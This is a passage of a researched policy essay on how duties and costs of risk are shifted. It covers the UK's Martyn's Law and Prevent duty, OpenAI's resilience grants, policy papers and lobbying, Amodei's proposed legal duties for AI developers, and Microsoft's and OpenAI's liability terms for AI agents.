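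The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir John Saunders, strengthened the case for a legal duty on venues. It found that the arena's operator, its security contractor and the British Transport Police had all missed opportunities to prevent the attack or reduce the harm. A member of the public had noticed the bomber and reported his suspicions to a steward, but the warning never reached the security control room. That failure lay with organisations, so more public vigilance would not have fixed it. Saunders recommended a legal duty on venues, but the inquiry also blamed the state. He later found that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, had missed a significant chance to take action that might have prevented the attack.

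The government consulted the public in 2021 and published a draft bill in 2023 that would have applied the duty to venues holding 100 people or more. After MPs and small venues objected to the burden on places like village halls, the government raised the threshold to 200. The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act became law on 3 April 2025 and gives venues at least two years to prepare (Elder, 2026, *Martyn's Law*). Its duties will apply from spring 2027 at the earliest, according to *What Martyn's Law means for charities* by Gibb (2026), who leads the work on the law at the regulator, the Security Industry Authority.

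ProtectUK's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025* (2025), a summary from the government's counterterrorism advice service, describes the two tiers. The table also lists the main duties, the Home Office's average cost estimates and the maximum fines.

| | Standard tier | Enhanced tier |
|---|---|---|
| People reasonably expected at once, at least occasionally | 200 to 799 | 800 or more |
| What the venue must do | Tell the regulator who is responsible; have procedures for evacuating people, bringing them inside, locking down and warning them | All of that, plus reduce its vulnerability to attack, for example through monitoring or searches, and send the regulator a document explaining its measures |
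| Estimated average cost per year | About £330 | About £5,000 |
| Maximum fine | £10,000 | £18 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

Venues need only do what is "reasonably practicable". ProtectUK notes that places of worship, childcare settings and some educational premises stay in the standard tier even if they hold more than 800 people. Many schools will therefore have to plan for an attack from outside while watching their pupils for signs of radicalisation.

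The Home Office expected the law to cover about 155,000 standard premises and 24,000 enhanced ones. At its estimated average costs, the total would be about £170 million a year, most of which venues and their customers will pay. The cost to each is usually modest. A concert hall that sells 80,000 tickets a year could recover £5,000 by adding about 6p to each ticket. A village hall that charges £15 an hour would need 22 hours of bookings to recover £330, which is a larger sacrifice for a place run by volunteers.

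The Act shifts the duty to take precautions, and their cost, onto venues. But it gives victims no new right to sue a venue that breaks its rules, so the injured and bereaved still bear most of the harm if the precautions fail.

### Neocleous against resilience

The political theorist Mark Neocleous would see all this preparation as part of the problem. In "Resisting resilience" (*Radical Philosophy*, 2013), he argues that self-help advice for the unhappy and national security strategy both train people to expect the next disaster and adapt to it when they could be fighting its causes. "Resilience is by definition against resistance", he wrote (quoted in Progressive Geographies, *How not to talk about resilience?*, 2013). In a 2015 talk, *Resisting Resilience*, he called resilience "the new fetish of the liberal state" and warned that alternatives become harder to imagine once a word feels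 natural.

David Chandler was by then launching an academic journal called *Resilience*, which the article had mocked as a neoliberal dream. In Chandler and Neocleous (2013), *Pre-emptive strike*, Chandler answered that such an influential idea needs more study, and that by Neocleous's logic Marx shouldn't have engaged with bourgeois economics. He also pointed out that neoliberalism had done very well without resilience, so calling resilience neoliberal doesn't explain why governments adopted it so quickly. Chandler thought Neocleous focused too much on security and disasters, and that the real problem might be resilience's promise to transform people by building their capacities, as in proposals to teach it in schools.

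Neocleous replied that critics had not ignored resilience, and that one of Chandler's co-editors had called the concept "disastrous". He argued that people can criticise an idea without founding a journal named after it. He suspected that Chandler wanted to influence policymakers more than to offer a genuine critique.

Chandler makes the stronger case in this exchange on whether to study resilience, but neither says much about who should do the work or pay for it. Martyn's Law is also hard to reconcile with Neocleous's argument, because Murray was not acquiescing when she spent years pressing a reluctant government for a resilience measure that many venues resisted. Neocleous could reply that her campaign focused on how to survive bombs and left aside why people plant them. That is true of the Act, though the inquiry did examine how the bomber became radicalised.

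Some of Prevent's critics want more resilience. Sir Declan Morgan, who chaired an independent commission on counterterrorism, called the present approach "not fit for purpose" and wanted to concentrate resources on "individual resilience" and social cohesion, according to GB News' *Prevent counter-terrorism programme 'failing to keep Britain safe', damning reports says*. He also wanted councils to lead the work through their ordinary safeguarding services, so the proposal would not leave individuals to manage alone.

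### Open and quiet shifts

Both Acts shift risk. Schools and hospitals have a duty they didn't have in 2014, and venues will have one from 2027. But Parliament debated and voted for both duties, and anyone can look up who has to do what. This is a better way to shift risk than FEMA's cancellation of BRIC by press release. The process doesn't make the result fair, but it gave small venues a chance to object, and the threshold doubled.

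Responsibility can still shift quietly after Parliament has openly voted for a duty. Parliament imposed the Prevent duty to stop people being drawn into terrorism, but most referrals now involve no identified ideology. Some concern children who are obsessed with violence, whom schools refer partly because they can't find help elsewhere. Parliament never voted to make a counterterrorism programme the route to help for disturbed children. The cut in council funding also happened quietly, since it required no change to the duty.

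Schools and councils are also poorly equipped for their Prevent duties. Most councils get no dedicated funding for this work, and schools may never learn why the police closed a case. Channel can't make anyone accept help, which is reasonable for people who have committed no crime but leaves the school responsible for a pupil who refuses. Venues get no grants either, but they can get free official advice, and they control their own doors and staff. Their authority is weakest just outside, where crowds gather. The Manchester bomber struck in a foyer outside the ticket checks, on a public route to the railway station.

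Oversight of Prevent may become more independent. In the Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026), the home secretary said that the unit handling complaints had moved into the Independent Prevent Commissioner's office, and promised to report by the end of 2026 on whether to give the complaints system statutory powers. But Prevent Watch objects that the commissioner's terms of reference allow reports to be withheld if publishing them would harm the programme's "effective functioning". That could arguably include a report on councils struggling to carry out the duty, which Parliament would need to see before deciding whether the duty still makes sense.

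## OpenAI's resilience programme and policy proposals

Parliament decided who in Britain must prepare for terrorist attacks, but much of the planning for how society should prepare for AI comes from OpenAI, which sells it. OpenAI and the foundation that controls it both promote resilience, and critics accuse them of expecting the public to deal with whatever the company releases. The foundation's spending does little to support that accusation, but the company's policy proposals support it somewhat, and the company's record on legislation supports it more.

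### What the foundation funds

OpenAI started small in 2024, when it and Microsoft set up the $2 million Societal Resilience Fund to teach voters and vulnerable groups about AI. OpenAI's nonprofit gave away only $7.6 million that year, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. When the company restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and received a large stake in it. It also pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience.

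Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs the resilience programme. His June 2026 essay, *Resilience in the age of AI*, defines AI resilience as "the ecosystem approach required to mitigate the risks of AI", so that society can benefit from AI as much as possible. The programme has four areas. In biology, Zaremba wants earlier detection of outbreaks and defences that work against any pathogen, such as indoor air cleaning and protective equipment. In cybersecurity, the foundation expects to focus on important organisations that can't afford good defences. It will also pay for research on how AI affects young people, an issue raised in lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT. The fourth area is the safety of the models themselves, which includes independent evaluations and research on making AI behave as its users intend.

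Model safety is an upstream measure because it changes the AI itself. By funding it as part of resilience, the foundation uses the term more broadly than most researchers do and supports some of the work that critics fear resilience will replace. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving the technical problem of model safety, and that the team now considers this only one part of what is needed. He still calls the technical work "critical", though a sceptic could read the change in view as a developer playing down its own job.

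In March, the foundation's chair promised in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) that the foundation would invest at least $1 billion within a year. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) have since announced further grants outside the resilience programme.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25bn pledged, with no end date | Curing diseases and AI resilience |
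| March 2026 | At least $1bn within a year | Life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes |
| April 2026 | $100m in grants | Life sciences |
| June 2026 | Over $130m in grants, not yet final | AI resilience |
| September 2026 | Over $125m in grants | Scientific datasets |
| October 2026 | $50m in grants | 163 community nonprofits |

The resilience grants are 65 times the size of the 2024 fund, but only about 0.5 per cent of the $25 billion. In early October, the OpenAI Foundation's front page still linked to Zaremba's June essay as its latest news on resilience. Zaremba doesn't say in the essay how the foundation will divide the money among the four areas.

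The foundation's wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI, so these grants move some of the cost of resilience towards a developer's owners, the opposite of what critics predict. But the grants are voluntary. When FEMA cancelled its disaster grants, states could sue because Congress had passed a law, whereas a hospital that wants help with computer security has no similar claim on the OpenAI Foundation. Independent evaluators that depend on the foundation's money may also hesitate to criticise OpenAI's models.

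### Fire and electricity

Zaremba's argument for resilience is mainly historical. Fire burned down cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. Electricity killed workers and passers-by in the years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in Manhattan in 1882. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, the National Electrical Code and independent testers such as Underwriters Laboratories made it safe. Zaremba thinks AI needs similar protections, built in years instead of decades.

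This history is a good argument for resilience, and an equally good one for binding rules on AI developers. Taxpayers paid for many of the hydrants and fire departments, but building codes restrict what builders may build, and a toaster manufacturer that wants a tester's approval must fix a design that fails. Householders have circuit breakers in case a toaster is faulty, but the manufacturer must still make toasters that don't electrocute people. Victims can sue a manufacturer that fails to do this, a protection Zaremba leaves out.

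Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because they were paying for the fires and wanted to know which products caused them. Similarly, AI developers and their insurers would have a strong reason to pay for testing if they had to compensate the people their models harm, but a much weaker one if the victims bear the loss.

Zaremba also takes the speed of AI development as given and asks society to keep up. Developers could make that easier by slowing down, an option the essay doesn't discuss.

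### Nine proposals for a resilient society

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper on how governments should respond to AI that outperforms the smartest humans. In the accompanying announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offered grants of up to $100,000 to people who develop them. By June, more than 400 people and organisations had responded.

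OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* has eleven ideas about the economy and nine listed under "Building a Resilient Society". The list does not specify who would pay for any of the nine, so the third column below is inferred from who would do the work.

| Proposal | Who would act | Who would probably pay | Before or after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and markets for preventing misuse in areas such as hacking and biology | Governments and private suppliers | Taxpayers, buyers of the tools | Mostly after |
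| Ways to verify AI output and establish who is accountable for it | Not stated | Unclear | After |
| Audits of the most capable models | Governments set standards, auditors check, developers cooperate | Developers, with taxpayers funding the standards | Both |
| Plans for containing dangerous AI systems | Governments | Taxpayers | After |
| Company structures that serve the public interest | Developers | Developers | Both |
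| Limits on how governments use AI | Governments | Taxpayers | After |
| Public input into the design of AI | Governments set up the process, developers take part | Unclear | Mostly before |
| Reporting of failures, misuse and near misses | Developers report, governments run the system | Both | Mostly after |
| An international network of AI institutes | Governments | Taxpayers | Both |

Governments would have work under seven of the nine headings, and developers under four. Salvaggio (2026) objects in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that the paper makes companies responsible for testing before release and then "hands everything over to the public after deployment".

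Two of the proposals fit that description well. The paper calls for governments to develop tools that detect and prevent misuse, and to prepare to contain "dangerous AI systems once they have been released" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). But three others would require developers to undergo further audits, report incidents and maintain a structure that holds them accountable to the public after release. The limits on government use apply to governments' own conduct, so they don't relieve developers of any responsibility. Public input would come mostly before release. Salvaggio is therefore right that the paper gives the public a lot to do, but "everything" is wrong.

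Salvaggio's complaint about money is harder to answer. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model that turns out to help people sabotage power stations. Governments should coordinate the response, since a developer can't order a utility to disconnect its systems. But the developer could pay for the response. The United States handles oil spills in roughly this way. The Coast Guard directs the response at sea, the polluter is liable for the cost, and a tax on oil finances a fund for emergencies. OpenAI's list of proposals contains no such charge on AI companies.

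The nearest thing is a national fund, proposed in the economic half of the paper, that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. The paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the money should come from. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, a favourable review, Gardels notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested elsewhere that the most valuable companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. A company worth $500 billion would pay $12.5 billion a year, far more than any resilience grant so far. But the fund would share out profits, not pay for defences or compensate victims.

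Salvaggio also suspects that OpenAI wants governments to fund safety research it used to do itself. He says OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of highly capable AI, but gave it 1–2%, on ageing hardware, before dissolving it in 2024. He adds that a successor team lasted 16 months. If those figures are right, OpenAI did much less than it had promised, but this happened well before the resilience programme existed. The paper's plans for auditing standards and stronger government institutes are also mostly about checking developers' work, which developers shouldn't do alone anyway.

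Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, quotes Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a United Nations office, who thought the paper deserved to be taken seriously even though OpenAI has as much at stake in the debate as anyone. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called it "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He thinks changes this large require years of political effort, and he would rather the industry spent its lobbying money on that.

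### The free-market objection

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that OpenAI wants too much government involvement. In *Welcome to the Machine*, Crews (2026) argues that subsidies, standards boards and public-private partnerships favour the biggest firms and burden small ones with compliance. Crews considers the government a more dangerous user of AI than any company. He would rely on private insurance, contracts and competition to contain risk, and complains that OpenAI barely mentions insurance.

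Crews also disputes the electricity precedent. He thinks regulators of power, aviation and communications kept industries apart and made them brittle. He cites the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, which shut down a major fuel line and left petrol stations on the American east coast without fuel. This is a poor example of too much regulation, because federal cybersecurity guidance for pipelines was voluntary until after the attack. The early history of Underwriters Laboratories suits his argument far better, because private insurers paid for the testing.

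But contracts don't protect people who never signed them, such as patients whose hospital records leak. Developers will insure against harm to strangers only if a court could make them pay for it. Crews's alternative therefore depends on liability law, and in 2026 OpenAI briefly backed a bill that would have weakened it.

### OpenAI and the lawmakers

OpenAI's best-known fight was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the most advanced models submit safety plans and face liability for catastrophic harm. In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, Nemitz (2026) recalls OpenAI's argument that the bill threatened AI's growth and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill also called for outside audits, incident reporting and public computing power for researchers. Salvaggio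 points out that OpenAI's 2026 paper contains similar ideas, but concedes that OpenAI may have objected less to the ideas than to a state government imposing them.

The next California bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 with lighter requirements for developers. It requires the largest ones to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI has accused OpenAI of trying to undermine the bill through intimidation, and of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to target critics. Goldman, who reports these allegations, also notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the biggest donor to a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's similar RAISE Act.

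OpenAI (2026) supports both laws in its June policy agenda, arguing that matching state rules reduce fragmentation and prepare the way for national rules. A company risks little by supporting a law that has already passed, so this support is weaker evidence of OpenAI's views than its actions while the laws were being debated.

The clearest attempt to shift risk was SB 3444, an Illinois bill that a Democratic state senator introduced in February 2026. PPC Land describes its central provision as a shield against liability for "critical harms". Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, explains that these meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, including harm from biological or nuclear weapons built with AI's help. To qualify for this protection, a developer had to publish a safety plan and not have caused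 the harm intentionally or recklessly.

Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that helps criminals do $900 million of damage. The shield doesn't apply, so victims can sue the developer under ordinary law. If the damage comes to $1.1 billion, the same developer owes them nothing, provided it had published its plan. The victims, their insurers and perhaps taxpayers bear the loss. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically holds companies liable for highly dangerous activities whether or not they were at fault.

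OpenAI endorsed SB 3444 in April, the same month it published its paper on a resilient society. It said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the shield, according to a report from the newsletter Transformer reprinted by Miller (2026) in *It's just a bill*. OpenAI said it had backed the bill because it helped to align state and national standards, and that some people had taken its silence about the shield for approval. That may be true, but the shield was the bill's main provision, so OpenAI's lawyers presumably noticed it.

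OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed a stronger Illinois bill, SB 315, which became law on 6 July. It contains the first American requirement for outside audits of large frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

### What OpenAI would accept

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal law published in June, proposes more duties for developers than the April paper did. Developers would have to evaluate severe risks, hire an outside auditor every year, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents after release. The plan also rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability, though that wording would still allow narrower ones. These duties and their costs would fall on OpenAI, which counts against the claim that it uses resilience to avoid them.

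Other parts of the plan would limit the law's power over developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would have to evaluate the most capable ones before release, but could only recommend changes. If the center missed its deadline, perhaps for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the state laws, but if Congress passed something weaker, developers would have fewer duties than they have now.

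The plan adds a government-wide resilience strategy, with public investment in defences against pathogens and hacking. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argues that such defences are needed whatever developers do, because advanced hacking abilities won't stay with a few American developers for long. That is true, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the defences.

OpenAI's position changed again in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that development should slow down if it cannot otherwise meet certain safety standards. He also endorsed four California bills awaiting the governor's decision. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

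Only one of the four bills puts its main duties on AI companies. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to check ages, assess risks and offer parental controls. Another requires DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, and the remaining two deal with the organisations that assess or audit AI. DNA screening is a good example of work that belongs downstream of AI developers, because the synthesis company sees the order and a chatbot's developer usually doesn't.

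OpenAI's stated reasons for opposing or weakening legislation concerned economic growth, which level of government should regulate, and consistent rules. It did not argue that society had become resilient enough. The Illinois shield would have shifted losses onto victims, but OpenAI supported it without appealing to resilience.

### Counter-evidence from OpenAI's conduct

Some of OpenAI's spending is hard to reconcile with a simple plan to shift risk. Besides the foundation's plans for model safety and poorly funded defenders, the company pays outside researchers to study AI risks through a six-month fellowship (Waters, 2026, *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*). In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI also pledges $1 billion to cyberdefence, partly as subsidised access to its own products.

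Altman also backed a September 2026 call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Slowing down is an upstream measure, and a developer that wanted only to leave society to cope would have no reason to support it. Altman's support required little of OpenAI as long as nobody had to act on it, but together with Lehane's essay it publicly committed the company to a principle that critics can now hold it to.

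All this makes it unlikely that OpenAI treats resilience as a substitute for safety work. A fairer complaint is that it has been generous with voluntary help but slower to accept binding obligations. OpenAI chose to give the grants and to change its position on slowing down, and it could reverse either decision, whereas an audit required by Illinois law continues even if the company changes its mind.

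### Amodei's plan for legal duties

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed obligations of that kind for the leading developers. They would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

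Amodei's proposal differs from OpenAI's June plan mainly in giving the government the power to stop a developer. Under OpenAI's plan, federal evaluators could find a model dangerous and recommend changes, but the developer could still release it if it disclosed their findings and its response. Amodei would let the government intervene earlier, during training, before anyone downstream has had to spend anything on defence. The waiting period would also place a burden of safety on developers that they can't easily pass on, because they would lose time as well as money.

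David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that an established company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. Crews makes much the same charge against OpenAI's proposals, and Nemitz, who wants tougher regulation, suspects OpenAI of seeking rules that only rich companies can follow. The concern is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer can, and a government with the power to block training could use that power to keep newcomers out.

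But regulatory capture is a less convincing explanation for the waiting period. A rule that delays the use of much stronger models places the greatest burden on the companies that have them, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. Lawmakers could reduce the danger to newcomers by applying the rules only above a high level of capability, as Lehane also recommends, and by having the government pay for evaluators at smaller firms. Sacks's objection is a good reason to examine who benefits from each rule, but it doesn't justify exempting developers from all of them.

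Amodei also announced that Anthropic would take some of these steps without a law requiring them. To improve security and alignment, it delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The pause in releases means that Anthropic loses sales while it fixes weak filters, instead of leaving banks and hospitals to deal with the misuse.

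The training delay helps them much less. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors have not matched the delay. A legal waiting period would apply to every leading American developer at once, so it should give downstream organisations more time to prepare, although it would not bind developers in China.

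## Microsoft's guidance to businesses that use AI agents

Amodei's rules would bind the companies that train the most powerful models, but many businesses buy AI from intermediaries, of which Microsoft is among the biggest. The Copilot assistant in its office software uses OpenAI's models, according to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*. Microsoft also sells tools for building AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by operating other software. It gives customers a lot of advice about using agents safely, and its contracts require them to follow much of it.

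### From countries to companies

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed a way to measure how well a country could deal with AI risks. In their framework, vulnerability covers background conditions that leave a society exposed, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers whatever helps immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures that make harm rarer or milder, such as training security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

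Applying the framework to Australia showed room for improvement in medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity. It didn't show whether Australia was resilient enough, because no agreed standard or scores for other countries were available for comparison.

One use they suggest is for developers to adjust their safeguards to each country, so a model with some hacking ability might get less attention where cyber defences are strong. This should worry critics of resilience, because developers could then do less at taxpayers' expense, as with the vaccine stockpiles. By the same reasoning, safeguards should be stricter in poorly defended countries, but developers have a commercial reason to apply this reasoning mainly where it lets them loosen safeguards.

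*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the framework to assess how a company's decisions affect society's resilience. A company increases vulnerability when it spreads agents into important work. It adds coping capacity by giving users ways to notice and stop failures, and adaptive capacity by making failures less likely, for example through testing. Simons and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that responsibility is shifted downstream, but their version of the framework examines the company's own decisions.

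### What Microsoft's documents cover

Simons and colleagues wrote 16 indicators, based mostly on recommendations on AI agents by a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. They tested the indicators on Microsoft because its agents reach many organisations, and because it publishes so much about AI that any gaps would be informative. They searched 21 public documents for 306 keywords, such as "kill switch" and "bug bounty", read the matches, and coded the 142 excerpts that fitted an indicator.

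| Group | Indicator | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reach | Microsoft promotes agents for IT, sales and personnel work |
| | Autonomy | It encourages firms to progress from assistants to highly autonomous agents |
| | Human-like descriptions | It calls agents "digital colleagues" that staff can "hire" |
| | Limits on use | Rules for customers; many sensitive uses trigger extra review instead of a ban |
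| Coping | Rapid intervention | Tools that block risky actions, but no commitment to emergency shutdown |
| | Logging | Strong: records of what an agent decided, and on what data |
| | Human review | Agents can ask for approval, but it is unclear which risks require it |
| | Putting errors right | Mostly repairs to systems, with no commitment to compensate people |
| Adaptive | Agent identity | Strong: each agent can have its own identity and permissions |
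| | Incident disclosure | Thin and inconsistent |
| | Rewards for finding flaws | General schemes, none specific to agents |
| | Risk thresholds | Defined tiers, but no ban on releasing models in the top one |
| | Testing before release | Strong |
| | Outside attack testing | Some, though Microsoft relies heavily on an internal team |
| Adaptive, with lasting effects on society | AI for defence | Strong: many security products |
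| | Tools for customers | Strong: a control panel for watching and restricting agents |

Coverage was strongest for safety features that are also products, and weakest for commitments that would cost Microsoft money or limit what it can sell. The number of matches doesn't reliably show how strong the coverage is. Risk thresholds had the most matches of any indicator, at 25, but Microsoft names no capability that it would refuse to release.

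The last indicator in the table is awkward for the framework. It rightly counts tools that help customers govern their own agents as a contribution to resilience, but these tools also help to shift the duty to act onto customers, who may have to pay for them too. A company could do well on this indicator by selling controls to people who need them because of its other products. Simons and colleagues notice the wider pattern and conclude that Microsoft's guidance shifts responsibility to customers "rather than making products safe by default".

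Simons and colleagues call their study an illustration. It covers one company, and public documents can't show whether Microsoft does what it describes or does things it doesn't publish. Nobody has checked whether a second coder would sort the excerpts the same way. That check would be useful because, according to the study's appendix, Microsoft's documents did not discuss rapid intervention, yet the study's evidence table lists automated containment and checks that stop risky actions. Some findings may also be out of date, since they draw on Microsoft's 2025 transparency report. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) has since announced an alliance with 18 universities for outside attack testing.

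### What customers sign

Contracts settle who pays when an agent goes wrong, which governance documents and marketing seldom do. The table compares Microsoft's and OpenAI's standard terms, though large customers can often negotiate better ones.

| | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for an agent | The customer, for the design and use of any agent it creates | The customer, for actions that agents take on its behalf |
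| Oversight | Customers must monitor autonomous systems, detect anomalies and intervene | Customers must set limits and review what agents do |
| Cap on the supplier's liability | What the customer paid for the product in the previous 12 months | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Copyright claims over output | Microsoft defends the customer, on conditions | OpenAI defends the customer, on conditions |
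| Customer's uncapped promise to the supplier | To cover claims arising from high-risk uses | To cover claims related to its own applications |

The duties in Microsoft's column come from two documents. In its Product Terms, Microsoft makes customers responsible for the agents they build, even those built from Microsoft's own templates. In its code of conduct for business AI, Microsoft requires customers to test their applications "thoroughly, continuously", control access, tell people when they are dealing with AI, and give users a way to report problems. Customers who build autonomous systems must also be able to step in, especially before irreversible actions, and must have controls to warn of failures and correct them. Microsoft therefore requires its customers to be ready to intervene and repair, but Simons and colleagues could not find a firm promise from Microsoft to do the same.

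OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, are shorter but similar. Customers must provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences, and they are responsible for purchases that an agent makes for them.

Microsoft's liability caps, which the contract-clause library Law Insider reproduces, are low for a small customer. Suppose a travel agency pays £3,000 a year for an agent that cancels dozens of bookings by mistake, and fixing this costs £60,000. Even if the agency can show that the supplier broke the contract, it will usually recover at most £3,000, or 5% of its loss. Caps like this are common. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, quotes one from Cohere, another AI developer.

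OpenAI's 2025 services agreement applies the cap to both sides, with exceptions that ConductAtlas still recorded in July 2026. These include gross negligence and indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses from somebody else's claim. The customer indemnifies OpenAI against claims related to any application the customer builds. Suppose the software company in the opening visa example had built its travel assistant on OpenAI's model. If the father sued OpenAI over his wasted air fare, the software company would have to pay, and the clause makes no exception for mistakes that originate in the model.

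Microsoft goes further for what it calls high-risk use, where a failure of its service could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. For example, a letting agency might use an agent to control the heating in empty flats. The service fails during a frost, and a burst pipe ruins the flat below. If the neighbour sues Microsoft, the agency has promised to pay the legal costs and any damages, without limit, even if the neighbour claims Microsoft was negligent. A court might refuse to enforce that promise, but a small firm would need a lawyer to find out.

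Microsoft warns customers that it didn't design its services for such uses. That is reasonable, because a supplier that charges a few pounds a month can't insure every boiler in the country. The warning is a good reason to make the letting agency install a thermostat that works without the internet, but it does much less to justify making the agency pay for Microsoft's own carelessness.

### The copyright exception

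Suppliers do take on some risk. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend customers sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output, and to pay if they lose. OpenAI makes a similar promise to business customers and exempts it from the cap on its liability.

Both companies attach conditions. OpenAI's cover lapses if the customer ignored its safety features, modified the output, or should have known the output was likely to infringe. Microsoft asks more of customers who build their own applications. Under its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, they must instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test whether it reproduces other people's work, and keep a report of the results in case of a claim. Some must also keep particular filters on. Berry (2025), an analyst of Microsoft's licensing, thought few customers would meet the conditions. That seems more likely for customers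 who build applications, since Microsoft exempts those who use a ready-made Copilot with fixed safety systems from these extra requirements.

The conditions also take some work to find. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) reports that Microsoft made an unannounced change to its main terms in June, removing a paragraph that confirmed the cover for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. The cover continued, but customers had to look for it on another page.

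Copyright is a sensible risk for suppliers to accept, because developers choose the training data and customers can't inspect it. A similar arrangement could work for some of an agent's mistakes. For example, a supplier could refund a wrong payment if the customer had set a spending limit, kept the logs on and required a person to approve anything over £200. Customers would still have a reason to be careful, and the supplier would have a stronger reason to prevent errors than it has when its liability is capped at 12 months' fees. Losses from agents may be harder to predict than copyright claims, but a supplier could limit the size of each refund to account for that.

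### Is any of this new?

Software companies limited their liability long before they sold AI, so a harsh clause in an AI contract doesn't by itself show that AI has shifted risk. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI suppliers' contracts with those for online software generally, using early 2025 data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts.

| Share of contracts in which the supplier... | AI | Online software generally |
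|---|---|---|
| Caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product will work as documented | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Claims rights to use data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Mack doesn't report how many AI contracts were in the sample. If there were only 50, the differences in liability caps could easily be due to chance, but the differences in promises probably couldn't. AI suppliers therefore seem to have kept the software industry's usual caps while promising less about what their products will do. They may have a reason, since nobody can guarantee a language model's output as they would a calculator's. The customer then bears the loss from that unpredictability, although the supplier knows more about it. OpenAI is better than most here because it promises business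 customers that its services will match their documentation.

Only a third of the AI contracts included an indemnity against intellectual property claims, so the copyright promises from Microsoft and OpenAI were not typical either.

A business that replaces a clerk with an agent might see less change, because it generally had to pay for the clerk's mistakes too. But it knew how to supervise a clerk, and a clerk is unlikely to make the same mistake in 400 orders in one morning.

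### Who controls an agent?

The best argument for making customers responsible is that they decide what an agent does. Suppose a florist builds one to answer emails. She chooses whether it may issue refunds, which accounts it can open and which files it can read, and Microsoft doesn't know her business well enough to choose for her. Similarly, Copilot shows employees only the files they already have permission to open. If a company has left its salary spreadsheet open to everyone, the company should fix it. The cheapest-avoider principle supports giving customers this work.

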